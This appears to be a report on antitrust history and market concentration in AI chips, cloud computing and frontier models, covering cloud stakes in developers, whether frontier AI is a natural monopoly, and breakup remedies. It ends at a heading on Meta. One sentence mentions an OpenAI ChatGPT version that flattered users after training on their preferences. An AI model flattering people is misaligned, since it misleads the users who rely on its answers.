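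The commission had more power than the Bureau, but the courts dismissed most of the complaints it filed in the early 1920s. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that judges would decide what "unfair methods of competition" meant, which made the phrase much less flexible. The commission's long investigation of the meatpackers led to a 1920 agreement with the Justice Department in which the packers promised to sell their interests in stockyards.

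In 1925 President Calvin Coolidge further weakened the Federal Trade Commission by appointing William Humphrey, a former congressman who had harshly criticized it. Humphrey helped turn the commission toward cooperation with business, and Lamoreaux judges that business interests had essentially captured it by the late 1920s.

Hostile courts were only part of the problem. The Justice Department won 64 percent of its antitrust cases in the first half of the 1920s and 93 percent in the second half, although it seems to have pursued fewer large firms. The commission recovered in the 1930s. By 1935 it was filing many more complaints, only about a quarter of which were dismissed, and winning most of the cases that reached the courts.

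### Conditions for workable regulation

Price regulation worked best where officials could easily measure what a company sold, such as kilowatt-hours or tons of freight. U.S. Steel's many products would have been harder to regulate. But officials could still find it hard to judge the costs of a company with an easily measured product, as Averch and Johnson's argument about electric companies shows.

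For regulation to work, the technology also has to change slowly. Electricity prices fell through the 1950s and 1960s, when utilities could count on a steady return and built plants ahead of demand. Regulators did much worse when a new technology arrived from outside the industry, as trucks did for the railroads and microwave links did for AT&T. The established firm had obligations that the newcomer lacked, so officials had a respectable reason to protect it. When digital networks began to merge telephone and cable service, Congress did not try to predict the technology. Instead, it used the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to direct the FCC to look for the points where established companies could block competitors. Brookings praises this choice but admits that much of the old AT&T has since come back together through mergers.

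An agency needs its own information and the legal right to use it. From 1906, the railroad commission could see accounts in a standard form. Roosevelt had only Gary's word to rely on in 1907. The Bureau of Corporations had data on the meatpackers, but prosecutors could not use it in court.

A regulator's independence is hard to secure, because an agency can lose it to the industry, to the courts or to a president who appoints its critics to run it. Independence is also not enough. The Interstate Commerce Commission was plainly independent of the railroads from 1910 to 1917, and it may have left them too poor to invest. A regulator that controls prices has to keep the firm healthy as well as restrain it, and that duty moves it back toward the firm's point of view.

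Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* proposes to solve capture by having a single agency regulate prices across the whole economy, an idea it traces to Roosevelt. It argues that industries were able to take over the many small commissions of the twentieth century because the public never watched them, whereas everyone would watch one powerful agency. The early history of the Federal Trade Commission is evidence against this, since business interests captured it within about fifteen years even though it covered most of the economy. But the FTC never had the power to set prices, and an agency that did would get far more attention from voters and from the companies it regulated.

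## Where control over AI is concentrated

When the government broke up AT&T, rivals could enter because one company no longer controlled both the local lines and the businesses that needed them. The breakup of American Tobacco replaced one big cigarette company with three, and smokers got little relief on price. Both industries were concentrated, but "concentrated" can describe three different conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

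Concentration most plainly means that only a few firms supply a product. It can also mean that a firm has market power and can overcharge its customers, or that it controls something other firms depend on, as Standard Oil did with its pipelines. These often occur together, but not always. AT&T controlled the local lines for decades while regulators kept local calls cheap.

The AI supply chain has five layers. Some companies design specialized chips, and others manufacture them. Data center owners install the chips and often rent them out. Developers use them to train and run models, which reach users through apps, other software and cloud marketplaces.

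| Layer | Main suppliers | Few firms? | Power over prices? | Do others depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Yes | Probably, at Nvidia | Yes, partly through Nvidia's software |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Yes | Hard to observe | Yes, more than in any other layer |
| Cloud and data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Yes | Unclear | Yes, especially OpenAI and Anthropic |
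| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, then Meta and SpaceXAI | Yes | Little sign so far | Less, since many customers can switch |
| Distribution | Developers' own apps, cloud marketplaces, office and search software | Mainly in sales to businesses | Unclear | Increasingly |

### Chips

Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to other companies, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips mainly for their own data centers. FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that developers could use the cloud companies' chips only by renting them. That has begun to change. Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

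Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google gets about three quarters of its compute from its own chips, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, its software platform for programming AI chips, which works only with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers used CUDA. Alternatives exist, such as the Triton language that OpenAI released in 2021, but changing chips can still mean rewriting a lot of code.

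Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was about 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year. This is very high for a hardware maker and probably the best single sign of market power in the AI supply chain, although gross margin excludes research spending. Nvidia's largest customers limit this power somewhat. Four or five of them provide about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all developing substitutes for its chips, which small buyers cannot do.

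Nvidia and AMD design their chips but rely on contract manufacturers to make them, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design, so a developer that leaves Nvidia for Google's chips still depends on it. Samsung and Intel are its main rivals in advanced manufacturing, but they have won much less of this business. Because TSMC negotiates its prices privately, outsiders can see how much the industry depends on it more easily than whether it overcharges.

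### Cloud providers and data centers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received about 61 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The market analysts at Synergy Research Group estimate the shares at 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each.

The trusts held much larger shares of their markets. Even after the 1911 breakup, the three leading cigarette companies made 80 percent of the country's cigarettes. Amazon's share would fall below the 30 percent at which the bills Brandeis supported presumed a combination unreasonable, though those bills covered national business and Synergy's figures are worldwide.

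A year earlier, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* had put the combined share of the three leading cloud providers at 63 percent. Amazon has since lost three percentage points and Google has gained three. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, now has 3 percent, while Anthropic and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave have 2 percent each. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

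These figures cover every kind of rented computing, including ordinary business databases. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch converts each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, based on top speed. Its data miss some owners. The 71 percent includes chips that Meta and Google keep for their own use, so it is not a share of the rental market.

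The five companies are spending on a scale that few others can match. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud and data center companies would spend about $770 billion on capital expenditures in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about four times their quarterly spending when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The current number of suppliers does not show whether costs like these leave room for only one or two.

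Three large sellers may be enough to keep cloud prices competitive for an ordinary business, but frontier developers are in a weaker position because they need so much computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2023, some AI developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips. One cloud company wrote, in a document obtained by FTC staff, that the quality of AI results depended mostly on how much compute went into training. A developer that lost its cloud allocation could not quickly build a replacement.

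Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably still goes to users other than the frontier developers. A developer that needs more can therefore try to outbid those users. Epoch thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. They would then bid mostly against each other, and Google would decide how much compute to sell to its rivals.

### Frontier models

Epoch estimates compute use for the five developers it considers among the world's leaders. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI used about 28 percent of the five developers' total, but its lead is uncertain because DeepMind could have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. These numbers are also a poor guide to sales, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025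 went to research and training.

The leading models come from a few companies, but there is less evidence that those companies control prices. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. In July 2024, it charged 15 cents for the same amount of text with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that did about as well in users' blind comparisons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also each offered the top-scoring public model at some point since 2023.

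Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on the index Epoch AI uses to compare capabilities. The average gap is about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against market power. A customer who can make do with a model four months behind the best has an alternative if the leading developers charge too much. Those developers may still be able to charge a premium for their newest models, since some customers will pay a lot for a four-month advantage. Anyone who runs an open-weight model also needs compute, often from the same few cloud companies.

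Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition. Refined petroleum also got much cheaper in the 1870s, while Standard Oil was taking over the industry. Standard's costs were falling too, and so are the costs of running AI models. Prices that fell much more slowly than costs would be a sign of market power, but outsiders do not know the developers' costs well enough to check. The changes of leader show rivalry between three companies, but they are weaker evidence that a new company could join them. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, reached Epoch's top five by 2025, but very few founders could raise as much money as he did.

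Investors expect at least one AI company to make large profits. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at $3.9 billion (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The valuation could reflect hopes of future market power or only of much greater use, and the share price doesn't show which.

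### Distribution to users

Developers reach many people through their own apps. OpenAI's products have around one billion users. Google and Microsoft can also add AI to software people already use, as Microsoft did when it built OpenAI's models into its office programs. Switching chatbots is easy, but many people will use whichever one is already in front of them.

Businesses often buy models through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a fee. Anthropic made about 44 percent of its revenue this way in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The fees it paid them rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also told investors that the arrangement lets the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers.

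Anthropic still earns more than half of its revenue outside the cloud marketplaces, so they are not a bottleneck like AT&T's local lines. But its reliance on them has grown quickly, and the companies that run them also supply most of its compute and own a large part of Anthropic.

### Cloud companies as part-owners of AI developers

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about three partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later. By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

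The staff described what they called circular spending. A cloud company invested in a developer under a contract that required the developer to spend a large portion of the money on that company's cloud. The investor received shares and rights to some of the developer's revenue, and much of its cash came back as sales, which reduced its potential loss. Developers got discounted compute and, to varying degrees, gave their investors intellectual property, financial data and information about how their models performed. Some investors also had exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions.

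The staff thought these deals might limit other developers' access to compute, make it harder for a developer to change providers, and give cloud companies information useful for their own competing models. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the companies' evidence ended in September 2024. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) disagreed with part of the report, and one other commissioner joined it. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic and then closed them.

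The investments have grown a lot since then. Lichtenberg took the Anthropic figures below from the company's final prospectus, the document describing a share sale to investors. The OpenAI figures come from Microsoft's report for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, as summarized by the Polish technology site CentrumXP.

| Investor | Developer | Money invested | Stake | Cloud spending the developer has promised |
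|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6 percent | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4 percent | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion | 27 percent | A further $250 billion |

Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 percent if it converted all of them.

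Anthropic has now committed to pay Amazon and Google at least $231 billion, however much compute it uses, which is far more than the roughly $51 billion they have invested in it. Customers and other investors will have to provide most of the $231 billion, so "circular" is a less accurate description than it was in 2024. The commitments still make it expensive for Anthropic to leave either company. However, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would mean that most of its orders are with other suppliers or above these minimums.

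OpenAI has become less tied to a single cloud provider. In October 2025, Microsoft told investors that its Azure cloud would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through 2030, or until artificial general intelligence arrives. In April 2026, the companies changed their agreement to let OpenAI work with Amazon's cloud. By the end of July, Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon now supplies OpenAI, owns part of it, and sells its own models.

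The shares do not give Amazon or Google control of Anthropic, because they carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can generally choose a majority of the board. The cloud companies' influence comes mainly from the contracts. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners might put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they had invested in, and might learn things about its operations that would help them compete. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

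The cloud companies also make money from the AI developers they supply. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of June. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Either company would hurt its own results if it withheld compute from its partner, so open sabotage is unlikely. A cloud company could more easily favor its own models in small ways, such as by giving itself new chips first.

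Some investors now own parts of competing developers. Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest cloud investor, joined Google, Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and two other chip companies in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's stock when it went public. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion of that.

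The arrangement resembles the "community of interests" that Thompson described in 1919, in which the same people owned every part of a divided trust. But those owners held majorities and could vote, while Amazon and Microsoft cannot use their Anthropic shares to direct it to compete less with OpenAI. Still, they have less to gain from a price war between the two developers, because a gain for one of their investments may be a loss for the other. Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes, as some have proposed, would remove that conflict, but both developers would still need to rent compute.

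## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

Wilson wanted competition in steel and tobacco but accepted that railroads were natural monopolies, meaning markets that one firm can serve at the lowest cost. The right remedy for a few large AI developers depends heavily on whether their industry is more like steel or railroads. If one company could do the work most cheaply, a breakup would probably either leave several companies each paying to train models that one could have trained for everyone, or let the strongest take the others' customers and become a monopoly again. If several companies can do the work about as cheaply as one, the greater danger is that the government will accept a single supplier and shield it from rivals, as the FCC shielded AT&T.

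### The cost test

Economists define a natural monopoly with a cost function, C(Q), which gives the lowest total cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if one firm can produce the whole quantity for less than two firms that divide it between them, however they divide it:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q1 + Q2 = Q

A market is a natural monopoly if costs are subadditive at the quantity customers want to buy, meaning that one firm can produce that quantity at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. This does not depend on how many firms are now in the market, so an industry with five sellers can be a natural monopoly and an industry with one may not be.

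In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost F, which is the same however much it sells, and then a constant cost c for each unit:

- One firm: F + cQ
- Two firms: (F + cQ1) + (F + cQ2) = 2F + cQ

Supplying this market with two firms costs exactly F more than supplying it with one, so it meets the definition however small F is. Almost any software would qualify, since developing it costs something and copying it costs next to nothing. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argues that some AI systems are natural monopolies but concedes that ordinary software also fits the definition. Ordinary software's fixed costs are small next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition wastes less. The practical importance of meeting the definition depends on how large F is compared with the other costs and with what customers will pay.

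A test for natural monopoly can also be too strict. McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly has become "a unicorn", easy to describe in theory but absent from the real world, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which services to regulate.

The constant unit cost is an assumption too. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once that factory is running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. Several firms have been able to compete in both air travel and power generation, although these industries also have high fixed costs and look like natural monopolies. If a firm's unit costs rise as it grows, as Brandeis expected, two firms can produce the same output at a lower total cost than one, even though they pay F twice.

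### A worked example

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, guess that training GPT-5 cost OpenAI about $1 billion and that answering its users' requests cost perhaps $5 billion. If OpenAI's users were the whole market, one firm could serve them for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would together need $7 billion.

The second firm can save money by waiting. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and they apply it to models of a given ability. The table shows how much a second firm adds to the total if it waits, and how much it adds if frontier training becomes ten times as expensive.

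| Case (billions of dollars) | Training, first firm | Training, second firm | Running costs | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both train at once | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| Second trains 8 months later | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 8% |
| Second trains 24 months later | 1 | 0.125 | 5 | 6 | 6.125 | 2% |
| Training costs rise tenfold | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 67% |
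| Training and running costs both rise tenfold | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 17% |

A follower that waits two years adds almost nothing to the total cost, but it sells a model two years behind the frontier. Firms at the frontier train at about the same time, so the extra cost of having more than one depends on whether the market grows as fast as training costs.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on the number of firms. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. After $5 billion of running costs, $8 billion remains, enough for at most eight firms to each pay for a $1 billion training run. If a run costs $10 billion, $8 billion would not cover one. If revenue and running costs also rise tenfold, there is room for eight firms again. The real number would be lower, because more competitors would push prices down.

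A trained model is a file that costs little to copy, so a breakup would not require anyone to pay again to train existing models. Any waste would begin with the next generation, when each successor company had to train its own.

### The case for natural monopoly

Narechania, a law professor, pointed out that once an AI company has a trained system, answering one more question costs it little, so the average cost per question falls as use grows. Narechania also described a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The first AI product on the market collects data from its users and improves. That attracts more users, whose data improve it further, until no rival can catch up.

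Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied the cost argument to foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and one such model, with small adjustments, could plan a holiday or find an error in code. A company that served both uses with one model would therefore spend less than two specialists. New companies would also struggle to get enough chips, data and experienced engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it, which is roughly what has happened. They thought a single producer would avoid duplicate training costs but gain a great deal of market power, though a market this large might have room for more than one.

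Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, expected only one or a few foundation models for each broad use, such as language or images. They stressed the price of good data, noting that Google paid $2.1 billion for the fitness-tracker company Fitbit partly to get health data. They doubted that free models would change much, because anyone who runs one at scale still depends on a big cloud provider. That dependence is a reason to worry about cloud providers, but it does not show that the models themselves are a natural monopoly.

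Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) took a more formal approach in the RAND report *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to the way companies make foundation models, and applied them to the market as it then stood. The method is sensible, but in this industry its results can go out of date within a year.

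In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek saw one model, GPT-4, with a large lead. When they published *Concentrating Intelligence* fourteen months later (Korinek and Vipra 2024), sixteen labs had made models that beat the original GPT-4 in users' comparisons, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

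Such a price war is consistent with natural monopoly and may even be a symptom of it. A firm that sells at running cost never earns back what it spent on training, so some firms eventually have to leave the market. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platform markets went through rapid entry and years of losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of state-of-the-art models played an important part in these exits.

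They write that as the investment needed for a leading model grows, a market of a given size supports fewer firms, but better models also enlarge the market. They could not tell whether the investment or the market would grow faster. In an interview summarized in *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania allowed that the market might be a natural oligopoly, with room for only a few firms. In the worked example, that would happen if training costs grew faster than revenue, but not so fast that there was room for only one firm.

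### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib think the warnings of monopoly rest on conditions that ended around 2024. They begin with the entry of new firms. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had money, data centers and the transformer, a new design for language models, and looked like the obvious future monopolist.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that companies following the leader limit what it can charge. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. After that, they argue, a leading company could charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no freely available model could do.

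Critics objected that DeepSeek's $5 million figure left out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that the published figure for GPT-4 also left out OpenAI's research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. Both replies are fair, but the second shows that the comparison is limited, because $5 million is the cost of repeating a known method and a company at the frontier also has to pay to find a new one.

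Goldstein and Salib also rely on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. They say that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes a thousand times as much, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get a model about 80 percent as good. But performance here means how well a model predicts text, and some customers may pay a lot for a small improvement in it. A bank that wants the best available tool for finding security flaws may not accept one that is 80 percent as good.

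Their case against network effects is stronger. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Engineers who design good practice problems matter more for this than records of users' conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found with a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. Korinek and Vipra, who worry more about concentration, also think network effects are much smaller for AI models than for social media.

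The value of user data probably varies by product. Network Law Review describes feedback from users as stronger in some types of foundation model than in others, while *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that concerns about data are overstated in general. Goldstein and Salib themselves give an example in which user data could become important again. Training a model to do an electrician's job might require observing people at work, because no simulation would be good enough.

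They also point out that AI models are not identical products. Some people prefer Claude's manner or find it better at writing code, and may pay for both Claude and ChatGPT even if one is cheaper. The cost test assumes that the second firm's product adds nothing new. If customers value having a choice, the second firm's spending on training is not all wasted.

Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that some market power may be useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt studied how the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages firms to innovate. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may be close to the best balance between competition and market power, because about four leading firms can earn high profits for a short time before followers compete those profits away. They recommend doing nothing about market power for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

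This argument is about policy, not whether one firm could supply the market most cheaply. It also holds only if the profits are temporary. Patenting in oil refining stagnated while Standard Oil dominated the industry, and patenting in telephone technology rose after the breakup of AT&T. Both companies had dominated for decades, which suggests that market power discourages invention when nobody can catch up.

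### Later evidence on the reply

The reply depends on training costs falling, but costs at the frontier are rising. Goldstein and Salib themselves cite an Epoch AI finding that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. This is consistent with the halving they rely on, which is the eight-month fall in the cost of matching an existing model. If the doubling continues, a frontier training run will cost ten times as much after about 27 months.

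The market has been growing quickly too. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026, and they give its 2025 revenue as $13 billion. An annualized rate and a full year's revenue are not strictly comparable, but the increase is in line with the growth in training costs. If running costs also grew at a similar pace, the industry would be closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it.

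The total cost of running models probably has not fallen far behind the cost of training them. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, but AI agents use far more text per task than earlier chatbots did. Heavy use of agents makes a second training run a smaller share of total costs.

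The worked example understates fixed costs because it counts only one training run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which the company would have to pay for regardless of how many users it had. If fixed costs and running costs were $5 billion each, serving the market would cost one firm $10 billion and two firms $15 billion in total. Some of the extra research would still be useful, since rival labs try different ideas. Goldstein and Salib argue that even leading experts cannot predict which approach will work, so several companies should place large bets.

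Developers have also begun to hold back some of their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. The four-month gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index may therefore understate how far followers lag. Holding a model back also makes it harder to copy, because followers often train their own models on the outputs of better ones.

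Restricting access to a model is a poor way to make money from it, because a model that few people can use takes few customers from rivals. Some of the advantage goes to the organizations given early access. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave access to Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, and Korinek and Vipra warned that this could put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage.

A developer can still use a withheld model in its own research, and Korinek and Vipra thought this could lead to monopoly. A lab with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next one and may pull further ahead each time, unless progress becomes harder just as quickly. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu,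 one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

If this effect were already strong, one company should have pulled away from the others. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept replacing each other at the top of public rankings. That is good evidence against a runaway lead so far, though outsiders would be slow to notice one if the labs kept their best models private.

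A monopoly that arose this way would not be a natural monopoly in the economist's sense. Rivals would fail mainly because they could not build a comparable model, not because of the cost of duplicate training, so there would be little reason to accept a single firm to save money. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, but they accept that spreading highly capable models could be dangerous.

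### The railroad comparison

Goldstein and Salib ask what would have happened if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. A few years after the first railroad opened, a rival could have built a parallel line for much less and competed on price. The second line would still have involved some waste, but not much.

The railroad comparison works for AI models behind the frontier, but it fits less well at the frontier, where the leader has to replace its model quickly. Track could carry trains for decades, while a leading model can lose its lead within months. Each new generation gives newcomers another chance to compete, but they have to pay the fixed cost again each time. A railroad's rivals also had to build along the same route to reach its customers, while an AI developer can sell almost anywhere over the internet.

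The railroads' price wars are a closer parallel. When two lines served the same cities, each could gain by carrying one more load at any price above the small cost of hauling it, but prices that low could not pay for the track. Railroads responded by forming pools, but their executives came to think these could not last without government enforcement. AI developers that sold near their running costs in 2024 had a similar problem, although investors have so far covered the shortfall. If that money ran out, some developers would probably merge or leave the market, and the survivors might ask the government to help keep prices up.

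Railroads also stopped being natural monopolies in many places. Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook on how trucks eroded the railroads' cost advantage from the 1920s. The textbook adds that regulation often outlasts the natural monopoly, and federal control of railroad rates lasted until 1980. If an agency supervised a single AI developer because having only one was cheapest, that reason might no longer hold within a few years, and the agency would have to be willing to let competitors in.

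## Breaking up AI developers and cloud providers

Breaking up AI companies could mean any of three things. A court could split one developer, such as OpenAI, into two companies that compete with each other. Congress or a court could separate cloud computing from AI models, so that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could no longer sell both. Or the government could make the cloud companies sell their stakes in AI developers and leave the companies otherwise intact.

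Most published proposals concern separating lines of business or restricting ownership stakes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists several forms of structural separation in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The government could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend structural separation, which American law has long used for networks and utilities. AI Now's list does not include splitting a developer into rival companies, the remedy that would most closely resemble the court-ordered breakup of Standard Oil.

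### What a court needs before it orders a sale

To break up a company under the Sherman Act, the government first has to prove that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals. The Supreme Court said in 1966 that growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is lawful. Under the Clayton Act, the government can instead challenge a purchase of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, without having to prove a monopoly.

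Winning the case does not guarantee a breakup, because the remedy has to fit the harm. The leading precedent is the Microsoft appeal of 2001. Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly by closing off the channels through which Netscape's browser and the Java programming technology could reach users. The trial judge ordered the company split into an operating systems business and an applications business. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the split, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on the evidence for it.

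The appeals court required stronger proof of causation for a breakup than for finding a violation. A judge can find a violation if the conduct merely "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to keeping the monopoly. Nobody can reconstruct how a market would have developed without the misconduct, and the court thought the company responsible should bear that uncertainty. A breakup requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the misconduct and the market power. The trial court then chose conduct rules instead of a breakup, and the appeals court upheld them in 2004.

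The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedy in the government's case over Google's search engine, explains how these standards work. Judge Amit Mehta required stronger evidence of causation for more drastic remedies, with the least needed for an order to stop the illegal conduct and the most for a forced sale. Google had argued that any remedy beyond such an order required proof that it would have lost its monopoly without that conduct. Mehta rejected that argument but still refused to break up the company.

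### Google search

In 2024 Mehta had ruled that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. For more than a decade, its contracts with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers had made it the default search engine. Google paid these partners more than $26 billion in 2021. The Justice Department and a group of states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. They also wanted Google to sell the Android operating system if competition had not substantially increased after five years.

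On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused both requests. He found that Google's dominance also came from lawful advantages, including the quality of its search engine and steady innovation, and he could not attribute enough of it to the illegal contracts. A sale of Chrome would also have reached well beyond the violation, because the case concerned the American market and more than 80 percent of Chrome's monthly users live elsewhere.

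Mehta also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky." Chrome relies on other parts of Google for sign-in, data storage, security and automatic updates, and he doubted that a buyer could recreate them without making the browser worse.

He imposed six years of conduct rules instead. Google may not make exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini AI app. It must share parts of its search index and some data on users' searches with qualified competitors, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. He let Google keep paying for default placement because he reasoned that if the payments stopped, many partners would keep Google as the default anyway, and Google would save billions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, testified that the lost income could put Firefox out of business.

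Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case." No witness at the first trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Partly because of this change, he extended the rules to the Gemini app so that Google could not carry its dominance over into AI. Generative AI also made the future of search harder to predict, and he wrote that forecasting was not a judge's strength. When he ruled, no rival had taken market share from Google.

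### Meta

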